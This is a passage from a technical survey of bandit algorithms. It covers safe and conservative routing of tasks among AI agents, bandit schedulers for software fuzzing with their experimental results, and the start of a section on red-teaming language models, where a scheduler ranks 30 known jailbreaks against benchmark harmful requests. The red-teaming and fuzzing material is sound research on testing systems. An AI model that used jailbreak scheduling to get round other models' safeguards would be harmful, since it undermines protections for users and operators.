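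But the router has to find that penalty first. Even with all four rates known, a penalty that starts at zero with η = 0.1 would take about 1,000 tasks to reach 2. Until then the new agent would get every task and cause about 30 incidents, and the final total would be about 120 instead of 100. The company could avoid the overrun by starting with a higher penalty or aiming for a smaller total, but neither change controls when the incidents happen or whose tasks they affect.

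### Staying close to a fallback agent

A company may not be able to wait until the end for its losses to even out. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require the total to stay close to the fallback's at all times:

μ(I₁) + μ(I₂) + … + μ(I_t) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t for every t

where μ(I_s) is the expected reward of the agent that did task s, μ₀ is the expected reward of the fallback, and α is the share of reward that the company is willing to lose. The difference between the two sides is the router's budget for trials. Each task given to the fallback adds αμ₀ to it.

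Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, makes each choice in three steps:

1. Find the agent with the highest upper confidence bound, as UCB1 would.
2. Work out what the budget would be after giving that agent the task, using the lower confidence bound (the lowest plausible average) for every agent whose true average is unknown.
3. If the result is zero or more, give the agent the task. Otherwise use the fallback.

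With μ₀ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, each fallback task adds 0.045 to the budget. An agent with no record has a lower confidence bound of 0, so one trial uses 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which is what 19 fallback tasks add. The router can therefore try the new agent on task 20 and, if the agent's lower bound stays at 0, again on tasks 40, 60, 80 and 100. If all five trials fail, the 95 fallback tasks should still produce 85.5 successes on average, which is exactly 95% of the 90 expected from using the fallback alone.

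Good results gradually raise the lower bound and allow more trials. For one new agent, pass-or-fail results and an error probability of about 5%, a suitable lower bound after n trials is

average so far − √(ln(n³ / 0.05) / (2n))

or zero if that is negative. (This is the simplest interval of Wu and colleagues, narrowed because pass-or-fail results vary less than the rewards they allow for.) Even if every trial succeeds, the bound stays at zero for the first three and is only 0.05 after the fourth. Suppose the new agent's true success rate is 95% and its record stays close to that. The fallback then handles about 600 tasks before the limit stops mattering, and the new agent can take everything from then on. Since the fallback is 5 points worse, those 600 tasks cost about 30 successes. If the company accepted a loss of only 1%, the fallback would have to handle about 5,600 tasks, at a cost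 of about 280 successes.

An obvious alternative is to use only the fallback until the budget could absorb everything an ordinary bandit might lose, and then to learn freely. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 22 in the example. For Conservative UCB the price of safety is a separate term. Its regret is at most of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where K is the number of new agents and L grows with the logarithm of T. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, so over a long enough period the second matters little. In simulations with a fallback that earned 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, Conservative UCB with α = 0.1 eventually did nearly as well as UCB. A rival algorithm, which had to meet the limit only in the last round, had lower regret but broke the limit early on.

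### An average limit and a sensitive task

The cumulative limit protects the company's average but not any particular task. Suppose every twentieth task is a confidential contract and the rest are routine. The router could give all the routine tasks to the fallback and all the contracts to a new agent that mishandles all of them, and still meet the limit after every task.

A contextual bandit such as LinUCB might well explore in this way, because its uncertainty bonus favours types of task that an agent has rarely done. Saved-up budget adds to the problem. After 1,900 fallback tasks, the router has built up a budget of 85.5, which is enough to allow 100 failures in a row.

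The company could set a separate limit for each type of task. It could then no longer use the budget from routine tasks for trials on contracts, but the contract limit would still permit five failed trials in the first hundred. For tasks where one failure is unacceptable, the new agent should have no budget for trials.

The limit also applies to expected successes, and the actual number varies by chance. Even if the fallback handled all of the first 100 tasks, it would have about a 7% chance of fewer than 85.5 successes.

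Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the cumulative limit to tasks that differ. The fallback can be a whole policy, such as one agent for contracts and another for press releases, and the running total must stay above a fixed share of what that policy would have earned on the same tasks:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α)(b₁ + b₂ + … + b_t) for every t

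where r_s is the expected reward of the router's choice for task s and b_s is that of the fallback policy. Their algorithm, CLUCB, assumes that expected reward is a weighted sum of features, as in LinUCB, and keeps a set of weights θ that are plausible given the results. It finds the choice that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. It then recalculates the running total under the least favourable weights and uses the fallback if that total would be too low.

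CLUCB's regret is at most a constant more than that of ordinary linear UCB, which grows roughly as √T log T. The constant is larger when α is small and when the fallback is far from the best choice. Kazerouni and colleagues tested CLUCB in simulations with 100 arms, four features and the tenth-best arm as the fallback. Over the first 1,000 rounds, CLUCB never broke the limit, whereas ordinary linear UCB broke it in a significant share of rounds, especially when α was small.

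The theorem's bound on the number of fallback rounds is much higher than the number in the simulations. With four features, limits of 1 on the noise and on the size of the weights and features, an error probability of 0.1%, and the company's success rates, the bound would exceed 10 million. The simulated runs lasted 40,000 rounds, and by then CLUCB's performance was converging to that of linear UCB.

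### Limits on every task

A stage-wise limit applies to each choice separately. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, write it as

P(xᵀθ ≥ b) ≥ 1 − δ for every task

where x describes the choice, xᵀθ is its expected reward, b is the lowest acceptable value and δ is the permitted chance of error. If b is 95% of the fallback's reward and the values of δ add up to a small total over all tasks, any algorithm that meets this limit also meets the cumulative one. The reverse does not hold. In Khezeli and Bitar's simulations, CLUCB broke the stage-wise limit at an early stage.

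Their own algorithm starts from a choice that it knows to be safe and mixes in a little of something else:

x = (1 − ρ) × (safe choice) + ρ × (random choice)

The share ρ can be at most the gap between the safe choice's reward and b, divided by the most a random choice could lose. In the simulation the gap was 0.448 and the largest possible loss was 2, so ρ was 22.4%. The algorithm learns from the mixtures how reward depends on each feature, and can gradually prove that more choices are safe. Once it has enough information, it makes the choice that looks best, provided the lower confidence bound on that choice's reward is at least b. The expected regret grows no faster than √T log T. In 250 simulated runs the algorithm never broke the limit, though at first it lost reward faster than CLUCB.

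*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) reduces the number of these cautious rounds, with a bound that grows with log T rather than Khezeli and Bitar's √T. One of its algorithms uses Thompson sampling. It draws a plausible set of weights and makes the best choice under them, considering only choices that would be safe under every plausible set. In one simulation, the fallback earned 0.5 and the lower limit was 0.4. The early mixtures earned about 0.475, and the algorithm moved to better choices without going below the limit.

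In these two papers, "safe" means earning nearly as much as the fallback, so the best choice is always safe and the algorithm only has to prove it. A limit on a separate harm is harder. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, require

θᵀBx ≤ c for every task

where the left-hand side is the expected harm, c is the most the company accepts, and B is a known matrix that links harm to the weights for performance. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first makes random choices from a small set that must be safe whatever the weights are. It then keeps only the choices that would be safe under every plausible θ and picks the one that could perform best.

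How well this works depends on the safety gap, the distance between the harm of the best safe choice and the limit. If the gap is positive and its size is known, a first phase whose length grows with log T is enough, and regret grows roughly with √T. If the best safe choice lies exactly on the limit, the router can get close to that choice but can never confirm that it is safe. Amani and colleagues' bound on regret then grows with T^(2/3). Over a million tasks, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

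They left open whether an algorithm could improve on T^(2/3). Moradipari and colleagues later reported that a modified version of their own UCB algorithm achieves √T log T in the same setting. They also allow safety to have its own unknown weights and measurements. This seems closer to routing, because an agent's skill at summarizing a contract gives little indication of how likely it is to leak one.

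### Why the router needs a safe start and a link

A stage-wise algorithm has to assign the first task before it has any data, so it needs at least one choice already known to be safe. In Khezeli and Bitar's design, this choice is the fallback, which must perform better than the limit requires. If the fallback exactly met the limit, ρ would be zero and the algorithm could never try anything else. Safe-LUCB instead starts from small actions, since an action close to zero can do little harm.

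The algorithm also needs a link between choices, so that it can use results from one to estimate another. In the linear designs, the shared weights are that link. A router with separate agents has no such link, so even after the fallback completes 10,000 tasks, the router has no evidence about whether a different company's agent would leak a contract.

Without a link, a stage-wise limit makes learning impossible. Suppose the new agent might succeed on 95% of tasks or on none. The router has no data to distinguish these cases until it tries the agent, and the first trial would break the limit if the agent always fails. A router that must be safe in both cases therefore never tries the agent. If the agent's success rate is actually 95%, the company loses 5 successes per 100 tasks forever.

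Choosing between agents at random does not protect each individual task. The router could give each task to the new agent with a probability of 5%. If the limit applies to the average over that random choice, every task meets it, because 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. But each task still goes wholly to one agent, and if the new agent leaks a contract, the owner gains nothing from having had a 95% chance of the safe agent. The new agent also still gets about 5 tasks in 100, just as it does under the cumulative limit.

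A real mixture has to limit what the new agent can do on each task. For example, the new agent could write a draft that the fallback checks, or work on one harmless part of the task. The linear algorithms apply only if performance changes in proportion to the size of that part, and the company would have to check whether it does.

Otherwise the first evidence has to come from a setting where the limit does not apply, most directly from isolated tests. If a new agent passes at least 92 of 100 independent tests, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the agent's success rate on such tasks is above 85.5%. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would pass at least 92 tests about 94% of the time. Rare harms require many more tests. For example, the company needs 299 tests without the harm to claim with the same confidence that it occurs less than 1% of the time.

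The company could also learn from less sensitive tasks, using a cumulative limit for public material and a stage-wise limit for contracts. It would then have to state how success rates on the two are related, for example by assuming that an agent's rate on contracts is at most 5 percentage points below its rate on public material. The router would admit the agent to contracts once the lower bound on its success rate on public material reached 90.5%. With the interval used earlier, an agent that succeeds on 95% of public tasks would need to complete about 7,300 of them to qualify. The company could not verify the 5-point assumption from public data alone.

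### Limits on actual harm

All the limits in the last two sections concern expected values, but an agent with an acceptable average can still do serious damage in a single task. *Safety by Design* puts the limit on the realised cost, meaning the harm that actually occurs:

P(C_t ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ for every task

where C_t is the cost of task t and τ is the most the company accepts.

The paper's model has one action with an adjustable strength, such as the dose of a drug, and both the expected cost and its variability increase with strength. For an AI agent, the strength might be how much money it may spend or how many files it may open before a person checks its work. The paper shows that a strength a is safe if

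g(a) × (m + κ √(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where g(a) runs from 0 at no strength to 1 at full strength, m is the expected cost at full strength, and κ describes the size of the random variation.

For example, let m be 0.2, κ be 0.1, δ be 1% and τ be 0.3. A limit on expected cost would allow full strength, because 0.2 is below 0.3. But if the variation is normally distributed, about 16% of tasks would have a cost above 0.3. The term in brackets is 0.2 + 0.1 × 3.03 = 0.50, so the limit on realised cost caps g(a) at about 0.6.

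The algorithm does not know m, so it uses the highest plausible values for cost and reward. It needs no fallback agent, because zero strength causes no harm. The router's equivalent of zero strength would be to decline the task or pass it to a person. In the paper's experiments, 0.02% of rounds went over the limit, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limited expected cost, depending on how strict the limit was.

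The regret bound grows with √T, as it does for an ordinary linear bandit, and does not depend on δ. A stricter δ can still reduce the reward, but the paper measures regret against the best policy that obeys the same limit, so that policy's reward falls too. In the example, a company that cut δ from 1% to 0.01% would have to reduce g(a) from 0.60 to 0.48, and the regret would not include the reward lost as a result.

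When a harm either happens or doesn't, a limit on realised cost adds nothing to a limit on expected cost. If C_t is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a leak, so limiting the expected cost also limits that probability. The distinction matters when harm varies in size. For example, an agent that exposes one unimportant record in every task has the same expected cost as an agent that exposes 1,000 records in one task out of 1,000.

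A fixed δ also lets failures accumulate. At δ = 1%, a company with 10,000 tasks could have up to 100 breaches on average. In their simulations, Khezeli and Bitar avoid a similar build-up by shrinking δ with the square of the task number, which keeps the total chance of any unsafe choice below 10%. They can do this because their δ covers errors in estimating an average, which become rarer as data accumulate. The random variation in a single task's cost does not shrink with more data, so reducing δ in the same way would eventually force the agent's strength towards zero.

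### Optimism and pessimism about safety

Safe-LUCB and *Safety by Design* combine optimism about performance with pessimism about safety. The router scores each agent by its highest plausible performance, but gives it a task only if its highest plausible harm rate is acceptable. "Doubly optimistic" methods use the lowest plausible harm rate instead, so they rule out an agent only once the evidence shows that it is unsafe.

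The difference is large for an agent with little data. Suppose a company accepts leaks in at most 2% of tasks of some low-risk kind, and its data leave the following ranges:

| Agent | Plausible success rates | Plausible leak rates | Usable if pessimistic about safety? | Usable if doubly optimistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 89–91% | 0.5–1.5% | Yes | Yes |
| New agent 1 | 85–97% | 1–6% | No | Yes |
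| New agent 2 | 88–99% | 4–9% | No | No |

The pessimistic router uses the fallback, so it collects no data on either new agent. The doubly optimistic router chooses new agent 1, whose success rate could be as high as 97%, and soon collects enough data to show whether that agent's leak rate is closer to 1% or to 6%.

The evidence that an agent is unsafe consists of actual leaks, which cannot be undone. If new agent 1 has a true leak rate of 5%, it would typically have to handle about 120 tasks, and leak in six of them, before a single check at 95% confidence could put its rate above 2%. By the same reasoning as for UCB1, a doubly optimistic method gives such an agent a number of tasks that grows only with the logarithm of the total, so the share of unsafe choices falls towards zero.

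This trade-off seems reasonable when the company can repair the harm afterwards, as with slow answers or overspending. The primal-dual score for long-term budgets involves the same trade-off because it uses the lowest plausible harm rate. For leaks of patient data, the company should get its evidence from isolated tests, where 149 results without a leak would support a claim that the leak rate is below 2%.

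### What safety must cost

The regret results so far are upper bounds, which show that an algorithm does no worse than a certain amount. A lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better. Wu and colleagues prove one for the cumulative limit. For some set of new agents, any algorithm that meets the limit has an expected regret of at least the larger of

K / (51.5 αμ₀) and √(KT / 51.5)

provided that T is large enough. The part that comes from safety is the one on the left. It doubles when the permitted loss halves, so the 1/(αμ₀) in the upper bound for Conservative UCB is unavoidable, and only a logarithmic factor separates the two bounds.

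The lower and upper bounds are numerically far apart. For ten new agents, 10,000 tasks, μ₀ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the safety part of the lower bound is about 4. The corresponding term in the upper bound is more than 14,000 even without its constant factors, which exceeds the maximum possible regret of 10,000. The theory therefore establishes how the regret added by the safety constraint changes with α, but a company would need simulations to estimate the actual amount.

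Wu and colleagues' lower bound applies even if the algorithm has to meet the limit only at the end. Checking the limit after every task instead of once therefore increases worst-case regret by at most a logarithmic factor. This is a good reason to prefer the cumulative limit to the long-term one, although their simulations show that exploring more freely early on can help in practice.

Under stage-wise limits, the regret added by safety depends on how the choices are linked. With separate agents and no outside evidence, regret can grow in proportion to the number of tasks, as in the example of the agent that the router never tries. With a linear link, the upper bounds of Khezeli and Bitar and of Moradipari and colleagues match, up to logarithmic factors, the √T regret that is unavoidable in linear bandits even without a safety limit. In this case, safety does not change how fast regret grows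 in the long run, but early regret may still be high. Moradipari and colleagues' bound on the number of cautious rounds contains 1/α⁴, so halving the permitted loss multiplies that bound by 16. Because this is an upper bound, it does not show whether another algorithm could avoid such a steep increase.

### Assumptions behind the guarantees

The contextual guarantees depend on success rates being linear in the features. Suppose a new agent succeeds on 95% of ordinary English documents, 93% of English contracts and 92% of ordinary German documents. A linear model with one feature for contracts and one for German predicts 90% for German contracts (0.95 − 0.02 − 0.03). If the agent confuses German legal terms, the true figure might be 40%. More results from the other three types will narrow the confidence interval around 90%, and the router will eventually treat German contracts as safe without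 having tried one. A separate feature for German contracts would prevent this, but only if the designer thought to include it beforehand.

The algorithms also need a limit on the size of the noise, and the noise has to average out to zero. Pass-or-fail results have a natural limit, but costs in money or records may not, and if the company sets the limit too low, the confidence bounds will be too narrow. A biased judge violates the second condition. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and the judge misses half of the failures, the agent's recorded success rate will approach 90%, and it will almost certainly pass an 85.5% limit given enough data.

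Knowing the fallback's success rate matters less. Wu and colleagues, Kazerouni and colleagues, and Moradipari and colleagues all give versions of their algorithms that estimate it during use, and regret still grows at the same rate. In Moradipari and colleagues' algorithm, not knowing the success rate multiplies the main term in the bound on the number of cautious rounds by (2 − α)², which is about 3.8 when α is 5%.

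Most of the guarantees also require agents to stay the same, which an outside provider may not ensure. If an agent gets worse after a long good record, the router is slower to drop it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of its first 2,000 tasks, and then an update cuts its success rate to 50%. With the lower bound used earlier and a limit of 85.5%, the router would stop using the agent after about 70 more tasks. If the update came after 10,000 tasks, the router would send the agent about 1,500 more tasks before stopping, and some 750 of them would fail.

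Wu and colleagues also study an adversarial setting, in which the new agents' results can follow any pattern. Their rule is to count the rewards actually received and try a new agent only if the running total would stay above the limit even if the trial earned nothing. An agent that suddenly gets worse therefore cannot push the total below the limit. The rule needs no linear model, and the only agent that must be stable is a fallback that earns a fixed amount per task.

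However, the performance guarantee becomes very weak. The safety part of the regret bound now contains 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀). For ten new agents, 10,000 tasks and a 5% permitted loss, this part is nearly 300 million. Wu and colleagues do not know whether this is a flaw in their algorithm or analysis, or whether the problem is that much harder. A company whose agents may change can therefore still limit its total losses, but it has no useful guarantee that the router will find the best agent.

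## Experiments on software fuzzers

Many theoretical bounds are too loose to show whether a bandit helps with a realistic budget. Software fuzzing is the easiest setting for testing this experimentally. A fuzzer can run about a hundred tests per second and detects crashes without a judge, and researchers can repeat a whole campaign ten times from the same starting point. They can also use programs with known bugs and count how many each scheduler finds. Teams that red-team language models rarely have these advantages.

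### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a small collection of valid input files, such as pictures for a program that displays pictures. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the stored inputs.
2. Alter it, for example by changing a few bytes.
3. Run the program on the altered input and record which parts of the code run.
4. Store the altered input if it made the program do something new, and discard it otherwise.

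Storing useful inputs lets the fuzzer reach deeper parts of the program in small steps. For example, if a program checks a file's header before reading the rest, the fuzzer stores an altered file that passes the check. It can then alter that file again to test the code that runs after the check.

The fuzzer tracks its progress in a coverage map, which usually has one entry for each edge (a possible jump from one block of code to another). For each edge, AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, marks a small, fast input that reaches it as favoured. The number of favoured inputs therefore can't exceed the number of edges, however long the campaign lasts.

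A bandit can choose which stored input to alter next, how long to spend on it, and which kind of alteration to apply. AFL++ normally chooses inputs and divides time among them using fixed formulas that favour, for example, fast inputs and inputs it has rarely used.

The reward is usually new coverage. Woo's schedulers for fuzzing without coverage information rewarded new bugs, but Luo and colleagues object that bugs are too sparse for this to be practical, since most runs would give the scheduler no useful information.

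### T-Scheduler

Luo and colleagues built T-Scheduler, which uses Thompson sampling to choose the next input in AFL++. Its arms are the edges in the coverage map. Each edge k has a belief Beta(α_k, β_k) that starts at Beta(1, 1). After every run, T-Scheduler updates all the edges that the run crossed, adding 1 to α_k if the run did something new anywhere in the program and 1 to β_k if it did not. To choose an input, it makes two draws for each edge:

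θ_k from Beta(α_k, β_k) and ψ_k from Beta(α_k + β_k, α_k²)

It then finds the edge with the highest product θ_k × ψ_k and alters the favoured input for that edge.

The draw θ_k is ordinary Thompson sampling. The draw ψ_k is the correction that stops the scheduler from repeatedly selecting the same few inputs, and its mean is

(α_k + β_k) / (α_k² + α_k + β_k)

In an invented example, 1,000 runs have crossed edge A and 99 of them did something new, while 100 runs have crossed edge B and 4 of them did something new. The means of θ are 0.100 for A and 0.049 for B, so without the correction the scheduler would usually pick A. The means of ψ are 0.09 for A and 0.80 for B, so the products of θ and ψ average 0.009 for A and 0.039 for B. With the correction, the scheduler usually picks B.

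ψ depends on more than how often runs cross an edge, although Luo and colleagues describe it as a correction for rareness. An edge with 4 successes in a million crossings has a ψ close to 1, and the scheduler avoids it only because its success rate is low.

The main argument given for T-Scheduler is that it has no settings to tune, whereas several rivals have two, and the best values are likely to vary from program to program. Another is the regret guarantee for Thompson sampling. That guarantee assumes fixed success rates, which fuzzing does not have, so the case for T-Scheduler depends on its experimental results.

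The experiments covered 35 programs, with ten 72-hour runs for each scheduler, and took more than 35 processor-years. Luo and colleagues counted bugs on 16 programs from Magma, a benchmark that records when an input triggers a known bug, and measured coverage on 19 programs from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers. The table shows two of the three versions of T-Scheduler, three of the eight schedules built into AFL++, and three other fuzzers.

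| Scheduler | Bugs, total over ten runs | Different bugs | Programs with the highest coverage, of 19 (including ties) | Scheduling time in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Scheduler with correction | 477 | 65 | 5 | 74 min |
| T-Scheduler without correction | 468 | 62 | 13 | 41 min |
| AFL++ FAST (default) | 472 | 63 | 5 | 1.4 min |
| AFL++ MMOPT | 471 | 63 | 6 | 0.9 min |
| AFL++ COE | 459 | 65 | 16 | 0.8 min |
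| TortoiseFuzz | 238 | 29 | not tested | not tested |
| K-Scheduler | 176 | 24 | not tested | not tested |
| AFL-HIER | not tested | not tested | 3 | 3.5 min |

T-Scheduler found the most bugs, but only 1% more than FAST, AFL++'s default schedule. Across one run on each of the 16 programs, T-Scheduler found an average total of 47.7 bugs and FAST found 47.2. The fixed COE schedule achieved higher coverage than any version of T-Scheduler.

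The large gaps in the table are with TortoiseFuzz and K-Scheduler, but they are weaker evidence about scheduling. Both fuzzers build on AFL, the older program from which AFL++ was developed, so the comparison mixes the scheduler's effect with the effects of AFL++'s other improvements. K-Scheduler also failed to run on two of the software packages.

T-Scheduler's overhead seems acceptable. It spent 74 minutes of every 24 hours (about 5%) choosing inputs, but still ran 94 inputs per second. Seven of the eight AFL++ schedules ran between 59 and 100 per second. The eighth, FAST, averaged 210, mostly because it ran very fast on two programs.

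T-Scheduler's advantage, where it had one, came late. After 45 hours it triggered nine bugs that FAST missed. Three were buffer overflows (reads or writes past the end of a block of memory) in functions that FAST had run many times. FAST gives less time to frequently used paths, while T-Scheduler keeps using them if they have led to something new. But FAST found five bugs that neither version of T-Scheduler in the table found, so a team with enough computing time might do better to run both.

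### Earlier bandit designs

EcoFuzz (2020) uses the stored inputs as arms and favours those likely to provide the most new information. It treats the choice as an adversarial bandit problem, which avoids assuming fixed success rates. Luo and colleagues point out, however, that this adds two settings, one for exploration and one for how quickly old results lose weight.

When a fuzzer measures coverage in detail, many more inputs look new, and they can flood its store. AFL-HIER, a hierarchical scheduler by Wang and colleagues (2021), handles this by arranging the inputs in a tree, grouped by a coarse measure at the top and by finer measures further down. A bandit chooses among the groups, and its reward is higher for reaching rare code.

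In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, AFL-HIER, which uses Wang and colleagues' tree, had the highest coverage on only 3 of 19 programs. On one of them, a colour-management library, it reached a coverage of 2,293, while the next best scheduler reached 1,370. AFL-HIER builds on AFL, so its poor results on other programs may not be due to its scheduler. The tree may be worth its extra overhead for some programs, but the results don't show how to identify those programs beforehand.

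SyzVegas (2021) applies reinforcement learning, the wider field to which bandits belong, to fuzzing the kernels of operating systems.

### Dividing time among programs

*Fuzzing at Scale* (Nikolić and Jain, 2024) uses whole programs as arms and new coverage per unit of time as the reward. This is closer to the problem of a red team with a dozen risk categories, because the arms are separate and some produce much more than others. The scheduler has more programs than processor cores, so it pauses and resumes fuzzers every tenth of a second.

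The experiments compare an equal split with three bandits. The simplest is epsilon-greedy, the second adds discounting, and the most elaborate, Boian, alternates between three discount factors and raises the share of random choices from 1% to 75% during the campaign. One experiment used 1,000 programs from the Ubuntu operating system for an average of 15 minutes each, and the other used 345 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software, for an hour each. The table compares each bandit with the equal split, counting each program as better or worse according to its own coverage.

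| Bandit | Ubuntu: total coverage | Ubuntu: programs better minus programs worse | OSS-Fuzz: total coverage | OSS-Fuzz: programs better minus programs worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | +15% | −47% | +11% | −17% |
| Discounted | +19% | −19% | +9% | −3% |
| Boian | +29% | +8% | +10% | +9% |

The simple bandit raised total coverage, but far more Ubuntu programs lost coverage than gained it, because the bandit concentrated on programs where coverage was easy to gain. A red team that judged its scheduler by the total number of failures found could similarly neglect categories where failures are harder to find, which is another reason to set a minimum number of tests for each category.

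Boian was the only bandit that beat the equal split on both measures, partly by moving back towards an equal split until three of every four choices were random. Nikolić and Jain reason that only hard-to-reach code remains late in a campaign, so past coverage then predicts future coverage poorly. Boian still divided time unevenly, giving some Ubuntu programs as little as 2 minutes and others nearly 2.5 hours.

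Nikolić and Jain also compare the gain from a better scheduler with the gain from a better fuzzer. On the Ubuntu programs, replacing AFL with AFL++ under an equal split raised total coverage by 14%, while keeping AFL and switching from the equal split to the Boian scheduler raised it by 41%. On OSS-Fuzz, the same changes raised coverage by 11% and 10%, respectively.

Each experiment was run only once, on the grounds that testing many programs evens out chance differences. This is reasonable for a gain of 29% across 1,000 programs, but less so for the small differences between bandits on the 345 OSS-Fuzz programs.

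The scheduler's overhead depends on how often it chooses a fuzzer. Very short turns would waste processor time on recalculating rewards and stopping and starting fuzzers. Nikolić and Jain do not measure this overhead separately. All four schedulers used the same short turns, so the comparison also does not show how much an equal split could gain from longer ones.

The same work includes a three-day campaign on about 5,000 Ubuntu programs, run once with AFL++ and once with another fuzzer, Honggfuzz. It found 4,908 bugs in 675 programs, and the total was still rising at the end. The campaign had no equal split for comparison, so it doesn't show whether Boian's advantage lasts. Each program also got little time, because three days on 30 cores comes to roughly 25 minutes per program for each fuzzer.

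### Newer schedulers

In *CAROL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) test a contextual bandit over longer campaigns. Six fuzzers work on the same program and share the inputs they find. Whenever a processor core is free, the scheduler picks a fuzzer to run for about two minutes. Its context consists of 15 signals, such as how long a fuzzer has gone without new coverage and what code it has been reaching. CAROL predicts each fuzzer's reward from these signals, adds a random amount that is larger when the prediction is less certain, and picks the fuzzer with the highest total.

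The experiments used nine Magma programs, with ten 24-hour campaigns on six cores for each scheduler. The table gives the average number of different bugs per campaign, summed over the nine programs.

| Method | Bugs |
|---|---|
| CAROL | 34.2 |
| Best single fuzzer for each program, picked afterwards | 32.0 |
| LEGION, based on upper confidence bounds | 29.0 |
| AutoFZ, which runs regular trials and favours the leaders | 28.8 |
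| BandFuzz, based on Thompson sampling | 28.4 |
| Best single fuzzer for all programs | 28.4 |
| CAROL without context | 28.0 |
| CAROL without exploration | 25.2 |

The two older bandits, LEGION and BandFuzz, did little better than one good fuzzer running continuously. They may still be useful, because a team doesn't know in advance which fuzzer will do well. CAROL found more than the best single fuzzer for each program. Without the context, it lost its whole advantage over the older schedulers.

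Exploration mattered even more. Without it, the scheduler settled on one fuzzer and never switched, as theory predicts for a greedy rule, and it found nine fewer bugs.

The campaign records help explain why a fuzzer's past rewards are a poor guide to its future rewards. Counting each fuzzer in each campaign separately, reward per turn fell during the campaign in 97% of cases. The fuzzers' reward rankings in one two-hour period also barely predicted their rankings in the next. The correlation was 0.06, about the same as between two random halves of a single period, so the rankings were mostly noise.

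Discounting old results made CAROL's predictions worse on all nine programs, although it had raised total coverage for Nikolić and Jain on the Ubuntu programs. CAROL's context already includes how long a fuzzer has been stuck and how far the campaign has progressed, which may be why it does better by keeping all its data.

The comparison has weaknesses. Liu and colleagues wrote their own versions of the three rival schedulers and did not test an equal split. CAROL's advantage over the strongest rival was statistically clear on only two of the nine programs; on the other seven, its lead was smaller or it tied. As with T-Scheduler, the differences appeared late. Every scheduler found the same 25 bugs in every campaign, typically in the first half-hour, while seven of the bugs that distinguished CAROL typically took between 5.6 and 22 hours to find.

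CAROL's experiments do not include T-Scheduler, which works inside a single fuzzer. No independent group seems to have repeated Luo and colleagues' comparison, in which T-Scheduler ranked narrowly above AFL++'s default schedule.

*RandSet* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) produced gains over AFL++ without using a bandit. It addresses the problem that a long campaign stores too many inputs for the fuzzer to choose well among them. At each scheduling step, RandSet randomly builds a small set of inputs that together cover everything the full store covers, and the fuzzer picks from that set. On average, the set contains 4% to 6% of the store.

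RandSet reached 16.6% more coverage than AFL++ on one group of programs and 3.6% more on FuzzBench. Xie and colleagues also report that it found up to seven more Magma bugs than the best existing fuzzer. It added 1% to 4% to AFL++'s running time. The results for RandSet and T-Scheduler come from different experiments, so they do not establish which method is better. RandSet's results do suggest that a fuzzer can gain a good deal from varying its inputs, without learning which ones are most productive.

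Some larger reported results are difficult to attribute to a bandit. *ChatHTTPFuzz* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports 103 vulnerabilities in 14 internet-connected devices, far more than three rival tools found. The tool used a modified form of Thompson sampling to choose which message template to alter, but it also used a language model to label the templates and write new ones, which may explain most of the improvement.

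### Coverage and security bugs

A fuzzer can trigger bugs only in code that it runs, so some coverage is essential. On the database program SQLite, TortoiseFuzz covered about 7% of the lines and found no bugs, while T-Scheduler covered more than half and found eight.

Running a faulty line of code is often not enough to trigger the bug. For example, a line that divides by a number from the input file fails only when that number is zero. Magma therefore distinguishes between reaching a bug, which means running the faulty code, and triggering it, which also requires the right data. K-Scheduler gives priority to inputs that might lead to new code. This worked well for one image-library bug that was easy to trigger once reached. K-Scheduler found it in 3.3 hours on average, compared with 34 hours for T-Scheduler with its correction. But K-Scheduler missed 16 of the 35 bugs that at least one of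 these two schedulers found.

A fuzzer that covers more code does not necessarily find more bugs. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, adding the correction to T-Scheduler increased the number of different bugs it found from 62 to 65 but reduced the number of programs on which it had the highest coverage from 13 to 5. This evidence is only indirect, because they measured bugs and coverage on different programs. CAROL's results include both measures for the same program, an XML library. CAROL covered 8,954 edges and found 3.2 bugs on average, while the strongest rival covered 9,210 edges and found 2.6.

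Large losses of coverage are stronger evidence about bugs than small ones. When Liu and colleagues removed exploration from CAROL, coverage fell by 16% and the number of bugs found by 26%. A difference of a few per cent in coverage is weak evidence, which limits what *Fuzzing at Scale* can show, because Nikolić and Jain compare their schedulers only by coverage.

Even a bug count is an imperfect measure of security. CAROL found 120 previously unknown defects in five widely used programs. Of these, 47 involved memory corruption or information disclosure, and the other 73 were ordinary crashes. Liu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit them. Nikolić and Jain found 4,908 bugs in Ubuntu and asked the maintainers of Ubuntu and Debian for an automated way to identify which were vulnerabilities, but the maintainers knew of none.

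## Experiments on language models and tool-using agents

Red-teaming a language model takes far more computation per test than fuzzing a program. T-Scheduler could run about eight million inputs in a day, whereas every CART test needs at least three calls to language models. A red team can therefore allocate only hundreds or thousands of tests. In experiments of this size, a bandit's gain depended heavily on what the team already knew about the target, and the choice of model for writing the tests sometimes changed the results more than any scheduler did.

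### Choosing from a fixed library of attacks

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies only how to choose tests and leaves the tests themselves unchanged. It uses a library of 30 known jailbreaks, attacks meant to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. For each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, a scheduler ranks the 30 attacks. The researchers then try up to five in that order, stopping at the first success.

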